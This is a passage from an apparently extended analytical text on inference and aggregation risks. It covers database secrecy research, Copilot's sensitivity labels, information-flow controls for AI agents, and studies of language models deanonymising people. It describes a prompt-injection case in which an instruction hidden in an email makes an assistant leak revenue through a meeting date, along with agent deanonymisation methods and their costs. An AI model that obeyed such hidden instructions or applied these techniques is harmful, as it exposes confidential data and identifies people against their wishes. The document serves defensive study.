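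A rule's confidence can also mislead. Clifton (2000), in *Using Sample Size to Limit Exposure to Data Mining*, gives the example of a rule that people with a doctorate in computer science are professors. If the rule has a confidence of 50 per cent and half of all the people in the database are professors, knowing that someone has the doctorate does not help predict whether they are a professor.

Clifton also cites Hinke and Delugach, the developers of AERIE, who listed seven kinds of inference. In the first six, a user combines a rule they already know with LOW data, as when someone who knows what a backhoe does finds an order for one. In the seventh, the secret is the rule itself, which is what data mining programs are designed to find. Database security researchers had given this kind much less attention.

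### Open records and a secret pattern

A statistical agency publishes totals and hides the individual records behind them. Clifton and Marks pointed out that BigMart has the opposite problem, because it is willing to show Dedtrees each purchase but wants to hide the patterns across purchases. Methods designed for the agency can therefore be useless to BigMart. Differential privacy, for example, would hide one shopper's basket but leave the milk pattern almost unchanged.

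Someone still has to choose the number for thresholds like those of Motro and colleagues. Clifton and Marks wanted something like the strong notion of "how much is too much" that statisticians have.

They also suggested that owners mine their own data before releasing it. A later part of their paper, *Data mining to detect inference problems*, returns to BigMart, which might release sales by product type and leave out the brands. If Dedtrees knows that Green dominates one type, it can still find out which other products Green's customers buy. BigMart has the brand names, so it can check whether the columns it plans to release predict them. On the 1998 panel, Linda Schlipper of MITRE called this use of mining tools one of the more interesting approaches to inference.

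Another option, proposed by Clifton and Marks, was to add selected errors to the data or leave chosen entries out of date, within a stated limit on how wrong the released copy could be. An owner who knew how a particular program ranked its results could plant false rules to hide the real ones. But Dedtrees needs reasonably accurate figures to plan deliveries, and an error large enough to hide the milk pattern might hide the tissue pattern too.

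### How few records leave a tool unreliable

In 2000 Clifton tried to determine how much data an owner can safely release. If the owner releases only a small random sample, patterns in it may not hold for the rest of the data, and an adversary who knows this has less reason to trust them.

His example is a secret aircraft at a secret base, SB. The adversary knows that bases X and Y support the aircraft and can read what each base orders:

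| Base | All orders | Orders in one sample |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 fuel | 2 fuel |
| Y | 1 fuel | none |
| SB | 2 fuel | 2 fuel |
| A | 1 fuel, 2 food | 1 fuel |
| B | 1 fuel, 2 food | 1 fuel, 2 food |

In the full table, X, Y and SB order only fuel, which suggests that SB has the aircraft too. In the sample, Y is missing and A also seems to order only fuel. An adversary looking for what A and X have in common will not find the aircraft. A different sample might have made the real pattern clearer, so Clifton looked for a sample size at which the adversary has good reason to doubt any result.

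He used a theorem about programs that sort cases into two classes. Let V measure how many different rules the program can choose from (formally, its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension), and let ε be the error rate that the owner wants to force on the adversary. If some set of rules would sort every case correctly, the sample size n should satisfy

n < (V − 1) / 12ε

For any such sample size, some possible set of data gives the program at least a one in ten chance of an error rate of ε or more.

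ATC might use this to publish old projects whose technology is no longer secret, without revealing which kinds of team build sensors. If the adversary's program predicts "sensor" or "not sensor" from the team's main degree subject, and there are 61 subjects, then V is 61. To force an error of 5 per cent, ATC has to publish fewer than 60 / (12 × 0.05) = 100 projects.

An example shows the reasoning behind the bound. If 40 per cent of ATC's projects shared one subject and each of the other 60 subjects accounted for 1 per cent, a random sample of 100 projects would miss about 22 of the rare subjects. The program would have to guess for projects on those subjects, and if it got half of them wrong, its overall error would be about 11 per cent.

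But the theorem guarantees only that such difficult data exists. If nearly all of ATC's projects fall into three subjects, a dozen records may be enough to learn the pattern, and the formula does not account for this.

The answer also depends heavily on what the adversary is looking for. In Clifton's example, each base makes at most two food orders and two fuel orders a month, which allows nine combinations a month and about 282 billion a year. If the adversary's program treats every combination as a separate case, the owner can release more than 50 billion yearly records, with one record covering one base for one year. (The calculation uses an error of 40 per cent, although an earlier passage in the paper describes the result as a 50 per cent chance of a 10 per cent error.)

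A sensible adversary would use broader categories. There are six if the program uses only whether a base orders much more fuel than food, about the same or much less, and whether its total is high or low. The limit is then 5 / (12 × 0.4), or about one yearly record.

Such simple rules would probably make mistakes even with complete data, so Clifton used a second formula for that case. If the best simple rules are right 75 per cent of the time, and the owner wants at least a 15 per cent chance that the adversary is right no more than 65 per cent of the time, the limit is (0.25 / 0.04) × ln(1 / 0.6), or about three yearly records. An owner who doesn't know which method the adversary will use therefore has to take the smaller limit, three records rather than 50 billion.

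Clifton accepted that the safe samples tend to be small, often tens or hundreds of records. He thought they could still be useful for testing new software, since a developer without clearance could work with some real data. An organisation could also use the same mathematics to assess the damage after a leak. Releasing only a small sample would not suit BigMart, because a sample too small to reveal the milk pattern would also be too small for planning deliveries.

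### Withholding the values a prediction needs

Chang and Moskowitz, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, studied downgrading in their 1998 paper *Parsimonious Downgrading and Decision Trees Applied to the Inference Problem*. In downgrading, someone with HIGH clearance releases data to LOW users. In their method, the person releasing the data first trains a decision tree on it to see what a LOW user could predict, then withholds a few more values to spoil the prediction while trying to keep the data useful.

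Their example concerns sunburn. The owner wants to release this table but keep Tony's result secret:

| Name | Hair | Height | Lotion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillary | blonde | average | no | burned |
| Janet | blonde | tall | yes | not burned |
| Tipper | blonde | short | no | burned |
| Paula | blonde | short | yes | not burned |
| Bill | brown | short | yes | not burned |
| Ken | brown | tall | no | not burned |
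| Al | brown | average | no | not burned |
| Newt | red | average | no | burned |
| Tony | blonde | average | no | withheld |

(The original also has a column for weight, which makes no difference here.)

A decision tree sorts cases by testing one column at a time. To choose the first column, the program calculates how much uncertainty about the result each one would leave, using the same entropy measure as INFER. Hair leaves 0.5 bits, lotion 0.61 and height 0.69, so the program starts with hair. Hair color alone determines the result for people with brown or red hair. Of the four blondes with known results, two burned, and they were the two who didn't use lotion. The tree therefore contains the rule that blondes who don't use lotion burn, which reveals Tony's result.

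If the owner withholds Tipper's lotion entry, Hillary is the only remaining case that supports the rule, and withholding Hillary's entry as well removes the rule entirely. Whether to withhold both depends on how much LOW users need to know about lotion. Chang and Moskowitz wanted to weigh the loss of usefulness against the gain in secrecy, but had not worked out how to measure either.

The blanks may also reveal information. Both blondes with a missing lotion entry burned, while the two who used lotion didn't. A reader who knows how the owner chooses what to withhold could guess that both missing entries are "no" and recover the rule. Chang and Moskowitz recognised the general problem but considered it more psychological than statistical. Work on refusals in controlled query evaluation suggests that the blanks do leak information, because the owner used the secret pattern to decide which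 entries to withhold.

### The tools an adversary may have

A data owner who tests for possible inferences with one mining program learns only what that program can find. In *Data Mining, National Security, Privacy and Civil Liberties*, Thuraisingham raised this objection to testing in general, because a user may have several tools and nobody can test every way of drawing an inference.

Chang and Moskowitz expected other methods to predict no better than decision trees, which would make their test cautious, but they planned to check this. Their table gives a reason for doubt. Suppose the owner withholds the lotion entries for both Hillary and Tipper. A program that skips incomplete rows is left with two blondes, Janet and Paula, and wrongly predicts that Tony didn't burn. A program that ignores the lotion column can still use all eight complete results. It splits the blondes by height and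 correctly predicts that Tony burned, because Hillary, the only other blonde of average height, burned. One case is weak evidence, but here withholding the entries fails against a second decision tree that handles blanks differently.

Clifton's limit avoids this objection because it doesn't depend on a particular program, but Thuraisingham reported another concern, that an owner might give safe samples to several groups, who could then combine them. Clifton had accepted that many small independent samples count as one large one, so the owner must keep track of everything released. When Thuraisingham spoke about mining and security in Melbourne in 1998, somebody suggested that the only solution was to release no samples. Thuraisingham objected that this could withhold data even when it was definitely safe to release.

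Thuraisingham also proposed placing a controller between the mining tool and the database to detect what a user was trying to do. This might stop an obvious attack, but it would have trouble detecting misuse by Dedtrees, because the company's good and bad purposes required the same records.

### The turn to privacy-preserving mining

Around 2000, researchers began to concentrate on a different problem, how to mine data without revealing it. In *Privacy-Preserving Data Mining*, Agrawal and Srikant asked whether a program could learn accurate patterns without seeing accurate individual records. In their method, the owner distorts each person's values before storing them. A program that knows how the distortion works can estimate the overall distribution of the true values and build a decision tree from it. In another paper with the same title, Lindell and Pinkas showed how organisations could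 mine their combined data without revealing it to each other.

Both methods protect individual records but preserve overall patterns, so neither would have hidden the milk pattern once Dedtrees had the results. Clifton, Jiang and colleagues (2007), in *Is Privacy Still an Issue for Data Mining?*, explain why preserving patterns suited the privacy debate. European data protection law and American health privacy rules covered information about identifiable people but generally not facts about a whole population, so privacy researchers could treat accurate generalisations as a benefit. Even so, Clifton and colleagues found that the new methods had had little or no commercial effect by 2007.

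They did mention protocols that might have helped BigMart, which let companies in a supply chain calculate a shared result without revealing their data to each other. Dedtrees could learn how much tissue to deliver without seeing any baskets. This works when both sides know in advance what to calculate, but it does not solve the original problem of releasing individual records while hiding what they show together.

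That problem remained unsolved. If a data owner could name the damaging rule, they could use existing methods to find the least data to withhold. For rules nobody had thought of, Clifton had a limit for small random samples but left open what would happen when users chose their own records.

### Mining and synthesis compared

An AI assistant that combines documents also automates inference, but it works differently from the mining programs of the 1990s:

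| | Data mining | Synthesis by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Many records of the same kind | A few documents, often of different kinds |
| Kind of conclusion | A general rule with a measured confidence | Often a statement about one case, with no measured confidence |
| Skill required | Preparing a table, running a program and judging the rules | Asking a question in ordinary language |

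The difference in the amount of data needed matters most for Clifton's limit. A mining program needs hundreds of baskets to find the milk pattern because it has no built-in information about shopping. ATC's assistant needs only a dozen records because its model already contains the relevant outside knowledge. Clifton described his limit as independent of the adversary's outside knowledge. That is true of the theorem's worst case, but an adversary who already knows the rule doesn't have to learn it from the sample.

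A mining program also left its user more to do than an assistant does. In the aircraft example, a program could report which bases ordered only fuel, but a person had to connect those bases with the aircraft and then suspect SB. Thuraisingham warned that mining tools let even naive users extract sensitive information, which had previously taken fairly sophisticated reasoning. An assistant also draws the conclusion about the particular case. However, a user can check a mined rule by counting records, while the "probably" in an assistant's answer may not be based on any count.

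An assistant that can run code can also mine data. Given BigMart's baskets, it could write a program to search for products that sell together, then notice the milk pattern and suggest the coupon.

Chang and Moskowitz's idea of withholding a few values is still useful when a language model replaces the decision tree. But their tree could use only the columns in one table. If ATC removes an employee's degree subject from the personnel file, the assistant may find it in the title of a thesis, an old job advertisement or an email congratulating the employee on a doctorate.

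## What an assistant's permission checks and labels cover

An assistant can combine only the documents it can retrieve, so a firm's first protection is the check on what each user may open. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs, is a useful example because Microsoft's published documentation explains in detail how Copilot filters documents and labels the results.

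### From question to answer

Suppose ATC keeps its files in Microsoft 365, and a LOW user asks Copilot which technology Project 40 uses. According to Microsoft, Copilot searches the emails, chats and documents that the user has permission to open. It adds the text it finds to the question, a step Microsoft calls grounding, and a language model writes the answer.

Microsoft builds one index of the text files on a firm's SharePoint sites, where staff share documents, but each user gets results only from files they can already open. The search also matches related words. If someone looks for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work, the search includes words such as "elated" and "amazed". At ATC, a question about cooling could bring up degree records that mention only cryogenics.

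Encrypted files have a further check. An administrator can give staff separate rights to view a file and to copy text from it. If a user has only the right to view, Copilot can offer a link to the file but can't summarise it.

### The highest label among the sources

Copilot's chat shows the label of each item it cites. For the latest answer, it displays the highest-priority label among the data used in that chat, according to Microsoft. If the user turns labelled material into a new Word document or presentation, the new file inherits the highest-priority label among its sources, along with any encryption that label applies. Copilot Cowork, a newer agent product, follows the same rule.

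The label on a chat answer is only a notice to the user. Microsoft's *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels* explains that labels "don't apply to prompts or responses directly". They take effect through the source files and any new file the user creates.

With only LOW and HIGH, the highest label is the same as the least upper bound, but the two can differ when labels have categories. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels* explains that administrators arrange all labels in one list by priority, and that each item can have only one label. Suppose a firm has a "Salaries" label and a "Medical" label, each of which encrypts files for a different department, and "Medical" is higher in the list. A report that draws on both kinds of data inherits "Medical", so medical staff could open it and read the salaries. The firm could create a third label for combined data, but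 the report would not inherit it, because an inherited label must come from one of the sources.

### When every source has the right label

Suppose a HIGH memo names Project 40's technology, and ATC has set all its labels and permissions correctly. If a LOW user asks about the project, Copilot can't retrieve the memo, so the model never receives its text. If a HIGH user asks for a document based on the memo and the LOW staff list, Copilot can use both, but the new document is also labeled HIGH, so LOW users can't open it. In both cases, the labels and permissions prevent direct disclosure of the memo's contents to LOW users, whether or not the model follows instructions.

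The HIGH user can still replace the inherited label with a lower one, although ATC can require a reason. Copilot also loses track of some labels. Microsoft lists several cases:

| Source | What happens to the label |
|---|---|
| Messages in a Teams channel whose team has a label | Copilot summarises them without it |
| Pages and lists on a labelled SharePoint site | Copilot doesn't display the site's label |
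| A labelled meeting invitation | The label covers the agenda but not the date or the recipients |
| Labelled data from an outside source, through a plugin or connector | Copilot Chat doesn't recognise the label |

These are labelling faults, and ATC can look for them and fix most. The meeting invitation also matters for inference, because a list of who meets whom can suggest what a project is about, even to someone who hasn't seen the agenda.

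### Twelve LOW sources and a HIGH conclusion

Copilot answers the LOW user's question from the staff list and the eleven degree records, and names the cooled infrared sensor. All twelve documents are labeled LOW, so the chat displays a LOW label even though the conclusion is HIGH.

The user then asks for a one-page memo, which inherits the LOW label, and saves it in a shared folder. Every LOW user with access to the folder can now open a document that states the conclusion outright. The next person who asks about Project 40 may get the answer from the memo alone.

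Microsoft's *Define Sensitivity Label Inheritance Requirements for AI Outputs* says that inheritance gives an output "at least the same level of protection" as its most sensitive input. The memo needs more protection than its inputs had, but the inheritance rule has no way to add it.

Administrators can also have Office automatically label files that contain certain kinds of information. ATC could use this to mark a file HIGH if it contains both "Project 40" and "cooled infrared sensor". This rule would catch the memo, but not one that described "a heat detector that runs in liquid nitrogen". The rule would also leak in the same way as a filter on the assistant's answers, because a LOW user could write a memo for each of the eight technologies and see which one the software relabels.

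### Checking everyone who receives the answer

Copilot normally checks the permissions of the person asking, but other people may read what it writes. In *Position*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) give the example of Alice, who uses an assistant to draft her emails, and Bob, who wants to know a project's revenue. Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting and hides an instruction in the message telling the assistant to look up the revenue in millions and propose that day of the month. The assistant finds $7 million in Alice's mailbox and drafts a reply suggesting 7 May. Alice sees nothing wrong and sends it.

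Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft propose participant-aware access control, in which an assistant uses a document only if everyone who will receive the result may open it. If Bob can't open the revenue figures, the assistant must leave them out or ask Alice for explicit consent. Microsoft's Channel Agent answers questions for everyone in a Teams channel, but Microsoft says it checks only the permissions of the user who asks, so it may summarise a file that other members can't open. Microsoft warns that user of the risk and lets administrators turn the agent off.

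The proposal also covers fine-tuning, in which a firm continues a model's training on its own documents. A fine-tuned model may reveal what it learned to anyone who uses it, so a person may use the model only if they may read every document in the training set. If a firm trains one model on everything, there may be nobody left who can use it. The firm therefore has to choose documents and users together. Suppose ATC has five documents and three employees:

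| Document | Adler | Brook | Chandra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optics manual | yes | yes | yes |
| Test procedures | yes | yes | yes |
| Supplier prices | yes | yes | no |
| Draft bids | yes | yes | no |
| Safety complaints | no | no | yes |

A model trained on the first two documents can serve all three people, which makes six permitted person-document pairs. A model trained on the first four can serve only Adler and Brook, but that makes eight pairs. A set of people and documents with no forbidden pair is called a biclique, and finding the largest one is NP-complete. As a shortcut, Bhatt and colleagues suggest trying each existing permission list as a group of users and collecting every document the whole group may read. Microsoft uses a method based on this idea in Copilot Tuning, a product for fine-tuning models on company data.

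Participant-aware control would help ATC keep secrets from outsiders. If a LOW user asks for a draft reply to a client, the assistant can't use staff lists that the client isn't allowed to open, so it can't pass on a conclusion drawn from them. But the control doesn't help when the recipients are all LOW users at ATC, because they are allowed to open all twelve documents. Fine-tuning has the same problem. If ATC's LOW files include old projects whose technology is no longer secret, a model trained on them could learn which kinds of team build sensors, and every LOW user could use that model.

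Bhatt and colleagues require that access to a fine-tuned model not give a user any unauthorised information, and they say their rule provably ensures this. The rule ensures that the user is authorised to read every training document. This meets the requirement only if those documents imply nothing the user isn't authorised to know, an assumption that fails at ATC.

### Labels that follow an agent's actions

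An agent is an assistant that can also call other programs, known as tools, to do things like send email or update a calendar. Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them through each tool call. Some labels protect secrets, an approach that *SPA* (2026) traces back to the Bell–LaPadula model. Others record whether the data came from a trusted source, so that a stranger's email can't direct the agent's actions.

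*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind called FIDES. Each document can have a label that lists its permitted readers. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read text derived from both. This handles the salaries and medical data correctly, because only people who may read both may read a combined report. Before the agent sends anything, FIDES checks that all the recipients are permitted readers.

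The basic version of FIDES gives anything the model writes the combined label of everything the model has read so far. FIDES doesn't try to determine which parts of that input the model used. It would stop an agent from sending Bob the "7 May" email, because the model had read the revenue figures before proposing the date. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a similar check, which can catch paraphrases and coded references because it examines both a message's wording and the records behind it.

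The drawback is that labels accumulate, and an agent's combined label can quickly become too restrictive for it to do much (*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, 2026). After reading one HIGH memo, the agent might be unable to send a routine LOW message. FIDES therefore keeps sensitive results in storage that the main model can't read, and lets the model pass them to tools by name. When the agent needs to know something about a hidden result, a separate model can read it and return a restricted answer, such as yes or no.

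A firm may decide to release such short answers because each carries only one bit. But three yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of eight technologies, so ATC would also have to limit how many answers a user could get.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of tasks that includes attempts to hijack an agent with hidden instructions. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack. Under the same strict enforcement, it completed 8 per cent more tasks on average than a basic agent when both used the model GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more with o1.

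Its formal guarantee is explicit secrecy, which means HIGH data can't flow directly into a LOW message or file. An observer may still learn something from the agent's choice of actions. For example, an agent might read the HIGH memo and book the cryogenics laboratory only if the project needs cooling. A LOW user who sees the booking can then infer part of the memo. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks because a stronger guarantee, non-interference, would prevent agents from doing most of their work.

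Non-interference requires that what LOW users see not depend on HIGH data. The assistant at ATC already meets this standard. It reads only LOW documents, so its output would still be "cooled infrared sensor" if somebody changed the HIGH memo to "radar". Stronger enforcement of information flow therefore can't solve ATC's problem, because no HIGH information has flowed. The reader lists don't help either, because anyone who may read every source may also read the result.

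(FIDES as described also checks only tool calls, not the answers it gives its own user. Costa and colleagues say a designer could add that check, but here it would find twelve LOW labels and let the answer through.)

### Removing details before the model reads them

*SD-RAG* (Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) instead uses one model to remove protected details from the retrieved passages before another model reads them and answers the question. An administrator describes what to remove in ordinary language, for example "names of patients". The answering model can't be tricked into revealing details it never received. The method scored up to 58 per cent better on privacy than the approaches it was compared with.

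Al Masoud and colleagues state that if one protected fact follows from another, their system doesn't guarantee that protecting one also protects the other. At ATC, an instruction to remove the names of technologies would leave "doctorate in infrared optics" in the degree records. ATC could add an instruction to remove degree subjects from records of people on secret projects, but someone would first have to notice that the subjects revealed the technology. An optional feature that summarises related passages together comes closer to addressing aggregation. The system's designers suggest that a summary might trigger a restriction that no single passage would.

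Much of this field defines its task in terms of stored text. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 135 works on attacks, defences and tests, defines protected knowledge as content in the assistant's document store that a policy restricts, and disclosure as releasing or reconstructing that content. By this definition, the ATC conclusion counts as disclosure if the HIGH memo is in the store, because the model has reconstructed part of it. If ATC keeps the memo in a safe instead, the same answer from the same LOW documents doesn't count. Denning's partition of a database had the same odd result when ATC deleted the name from its tables.

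### Tallam's question about the result

Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, states the missing question formally. Suppose a user, or agents working for that user, may read each of the resources d₁ to dⱼ. A synthesis function f combines them into a result r:

f(d₁, d₂, …, dⱼ) → r

The question is whether r is authorised for the person who asked. Lin had already defined aggregation by comparing the label a set deserves with the labels on its items. Tallam argues that the problem is harder with AI agents because f is a neural network with no formal specification. The agents may also choose their sources as they go, and the user may not know which sources contributed.

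Tallam's own formal model can't answer the question. Its authorisation function takes a person, a stored resource and a time, and returns "allow" or "deny". A conclusion that the model has just produced isn't a stored resource, so the function has no value for it until somebody decides how sensitive it is. Tallam acknowledges that the general problem is unsolved and proposes three partial measures:

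- keep a record of the sources behind each result, so that a reviewer can inspect them later;
- write policies on which resources a person may combine, and enforce them before the system returns a result;
- track how each result depends on earlier steps.

Only the policy on combinations would have stopped the answer at ATC. The firm could forbid any answer that draws on both a project's staff list and its members' degree records, much like a constraint in LOCK Data Views. As in 1996, someone has to identify the combination in advance. The record of sources would at least let ATC find out afterwards how a LOW user learned the name.

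Another of Tallam's examples shows how this can conflict with secrecy. An analyst asks several agents to summarise the liabilities that could change a company's valuation, but the agents are not allowed to open a restricted memo that describes a possible liability. Tallam argues that the analyst may receive a partial summary as long as it isn't presented as complete. That is fair to the analyst, who might otherwise approve a bad purchase. But telling the analyst that something relevant is missing reveals that the memo exists, and perhaps that the valuation is too high.

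Tallam also reports three failures from a real business platform, including one in which a user kept working with wider permissions after a connection to a restricted workspace failed. The failures show that ordinary engineering mistakes can weaken permission checks. None involved an unauthorised conclusion drawn from authorised sources.

### Whether synthesis is a breach

One can argue that nothing went wrong at ATC. The user had permission to open all twelve documents, and a LOW analyst with some knowledge of optics could have reached the same conclusion without the assistant. ATC wouldn't discipline the analyst for that. If the conclusion is too sensitive for LOW users, the mistake was labeling the documents LOW, and the firm should correct the labels instead of blaming the software. Treating every new conclusion as a possible breach would also prevent the assistant from doing much of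 what ATC bought it for.

This is a good argument about blame, but it doesn't show that the secret is safe. The test that Dobkin and colleagues used in 1979, like Denning's later one, depends only on what a user ends up knowing, so the analyst with the pencil fails it too. The main difference is that using the assistant takes less effort.

ATC may have relied on that effort without writing it down. Suppose a knowledgeable analyst needs half an hour to find and compare the records for one project. A thousand projects would take 500 hours, or more than twelve working weeks, and somebody would probably notice. An assistant could work through the same projects while the user did something else. The same labels and permissions now let many more people learn secrets, and each person can learn many more of them.

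Microsoft lets administrators make files harder to find without changing who may open them. They can remove a SharePoint site from the search index, which Microsoft suggests for sensitive material such as payroll. People with permission can still read the site's files, but they have to know where to look. Separate rights to view and copy can have a similar effect. ATC could let all LOW users view degree records but give only personnel clerks the right to copy from them. Copilot could then use the records to help a clerk, while anyone else would have to open all eleven and read them.

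Effort is a weak defence against a spy who wants one particular secret, since half an hour is not long to spend on it. It works better against casual curiosity and bulk collection. It also gets weaker whenever a new tool makes the work easier, even if nobody at ATC changes a permission.

Both sides are partly right. Neither the LOW user nor the assistant broke a rule. But ATC set its labels when combining the records took time and expertise, and installing the assistant removed much of that protection. The firm should have reviewed its LOW labels before switching the assistant on, starting with the records that describe its secret projects.

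## Evidence that language models infer facts nobody disclosed

ATC needs to worry about its assistant only if language models are good at combining scattered clues. Researchers have tested this since 2023, mostly with facts about people, because people's public writing is much easier to collect than a firm's internal files. In these tests, as at ATC, the model adds outside knowledge to what it reads.

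### Personal details in forum comments

GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, inferred that the writer of an online comment lived in Melbourne, although the comment didn't name a city. The writer had complained about always getting stuck at an intersection on the way to work, waiting for a "hook turn", which drivers in Melbourne often have to make.

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments. They spent about 112 hours reading the profiles themselves and recording up to eight attributes for each person, including age, occupation, location and income. They then gave the comments to nine language models and asked for three guesses at each attribute, best first.

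GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' answer 85.5 per cent of the time, and one of its three guesses matched 95.2 per cent of the time. It did best on sex (97.8 per cent) and worst on income (62.5 per cent). The Reddit users never confirmed the researchers' answers, so if the researchers and GPT-4 made the same mistake, it counted as correct. But the researchers had more information than GPT-4, because they could see which forum each comment came from and could use a search engine for difficult cases. They needed the forum's name for 51 of the answers, and GPT-4 inferred many of those from the comments alone.

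Staab and colleagues also ran the comments through a commercial anonymisation tool that blanked out places, dates, ages, organisations and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from 86 to about 55 per cent, which is still high for text with no place names. The tool helped most when a comment had stated the fact outright. Accuracy fell by 41 percentage points on the easiest attributes and by only 8 on the hardest.

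### Naming 226 people

Knowing that someone is a 40-year-old engineer in Melbourne is not enough to identify them. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether an agent could find a person's name from their posts.

Researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities they could check because the users had linked to their own pages on the professional network LinkedIn. A language model summarised each person's posts and removed names, links and account handles. An agent with web search then tried to identify each person, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. It named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for the rest.

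The agent gave 251 answers, of which 226 were right, so its precision, the share of its answers that were right, was 90 per cent. It could have named 338 people, so its recall, the share of those people it named correctly, was 67 per cent. An agent can usually raise its precision by answering only when it is confident, but this lowers its recall.

Low recall does little to protect ATC. An assistant with 99 per cent precision and 5 per cent recall would still reveal the technology of 50 projects out of 1,000, and a user could rely on almost every answer.

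Lermen and colleagues warn that their edited profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. Somebody who links a forum account to their real name probably hasn't been careful about what they post there, so the 67 per cent figure is likely to be too high for people who are trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues expected the rate of wrong guesses to carry over better to other accounts. On two smaller groups of Reddit users, the agent had a recall of 25 to 52 per cent and a precision of 72 to 90 per cent.

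Precision also depends on what share of the projects are secret. Suppose a program names the right technology for half of ATC's secret projects, a wrong one for 5 per cent of them, and a secret technology for 5 per cent of the projects that don't have one. If all 1,000 projects are secret, it gives 500 right answers and 50 wrong ones, a precision of 91 per cent. If only 100 are secret, it gives 50 right answers, 5 wrong ones about secret projects and 45 wrong ones about the others, a precision of 50 per cent. A user who doesn't know which projects are secret would have to check every answer.

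Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's comments into an earlier and a later half and had a program match the halves. They calculated that if only one person in 10,000 had a matching half to find, the program could still find about 9 per cent of the matches, and 90 per cent of the matches it proposed would be correct.

### One account among 89,000

The web agent's success partly reflects how good its search engine was. To measure the contribution of the language models, the same team built a separate program that didn't search the web. It started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News, in four stages:

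1. A model summarises what each account reveals about its owner.
2. An embedding search, like the one in a retrieval-augmented assistant, finds the 100 summaries closest to the LinkedIn profile.
3. A model compares these candidates with the profile and picks one or none.
4. A model rates its confidence in the match, and the program discards matches below a chosen level.

At 99 per cent precision, an older matching method had a recall of 0.1 per cent. The embedding search alone reached 4.4 per cent, and adding the comparison raised this to 45.1 per cent. The older method is a weak baseline because its inventors designed it for tables of film ratings, and the team had to adapt it to lists of cities, employers and programming languages. The tenfold gain from the comparison is more informative, because it shows that most of the improvement came from a model that could weigh several details together,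 and only a small part from finding documents on a similar subject.

Increasing the number of candidate accounts gave people surprisingly little protection. At 90 per cent precision, recall fell from 68 per cent with 1,000 candidates to 55 per cent with all 89,000.

People who wrote more were much easier to find. In a test on Reddit's film forums, the program tried to match each person's comments in one forum with their comments in others. At 90 per cent precision, it found 3 per cent of the people who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. This partly supports rules that limit how many items a user can collect, although in this test, too, there was no particular number at which the collection became dangerous.

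### Scientists who described their research

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, conducted by an AI program, about how people use AI at work. Of these, 125 were with scientists. Anthropic had removed some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found that 24 of the scientists' transcripts mentioned published work, then used a language model with web search to link 6 of the 24 to particular publications. Some of these publications were theses, which have a single author and so identified the scientist.

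The model had labeled seven matches as very high confidence. Li checked all seven by hand and rejected one, because the project the scientist described still seemed to be under review. In several interviews, no single answer identified the scientist, but the AI interviewer's follow-up questions drew out details that did so in combination.

Lermen and colleagues later ran an agent on 33 of the transcripts. It named 11 scientists, but in two cases the transcript was inconsistent with the named person's career. The other 9 identifications rest on the researchers' own judgement, and no scientist confirmed one. Those 9 are 7 per cent of the 125 scientists interviewed, most of whom hadn't discussed published work in enough detail to search for it.

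Anthropic replied to Li that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li thought participants might reasonably have expected anonymity. The disagreement resembles the one about ATC's assistant. The scientists had agreed to release each sentence, but it isn't clear that any of them had agreed to release what the sentences revealed together.

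### What it costs and how much skill it takes

Lermen and colleagues argue that their agents made the investigation cheap, not that they found clues a good investigator would have missed. In 2023, Staab and colleagues estimated that a model was 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster than the people who labelled the profiles. In January 2026, Li reported that each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

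If an agent could investigate an ATC project for the same cost as a Hacker News profile, a thousand projects would cost $1,000 to $4,000, compared with 500 hours of an analyst's time. This estimate is rough, because an ATC project might be easier or harder to investigate than a forum user, but the true cost would have to be many times higher to protect the firm.

The best evidence about skill comes from a repeat of a famous experiment. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov designed a matching method and used it to show that a few film ratings could identify a person in supposedly anonymous Netflix records. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (March 2026), Ko, Jeong and colleagues gave two agents plain instructions in English and let them write their own code. Each agent received a few of one person's ratings, with errors added to the stars and dates, and had to find that person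 among 1,000 anonymous records.

| Ratings provided | Designed method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3–98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7–97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 4 | 90.5–91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 56.0–60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |

GPT-5 matched or beat the designed method every time, and did much better when it had only two ratings. Claude 4.5 beat the method only with four ratings, but came close in the other rows. Either agent would let someone with no training in statistics get most of the results that once required a specialist.

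Users may not need to write a program, since Li had similar success with ordinary chat services that had web search. Checking the answers still took expertise. Li had to read both the transcripts and the scientific papers to find the one bad match among seven. An ATC user with no knowledge of optics would find it hard to tell a good guess about a sensor from a bad one.

### A secret split between several agents

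These experiments used public writing about individuals. A closer parallel to ATC is a firm whose departments each hold part of a secret. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal tested this arrangement in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (September 2025) with groups of AI agents, each guarding one table.

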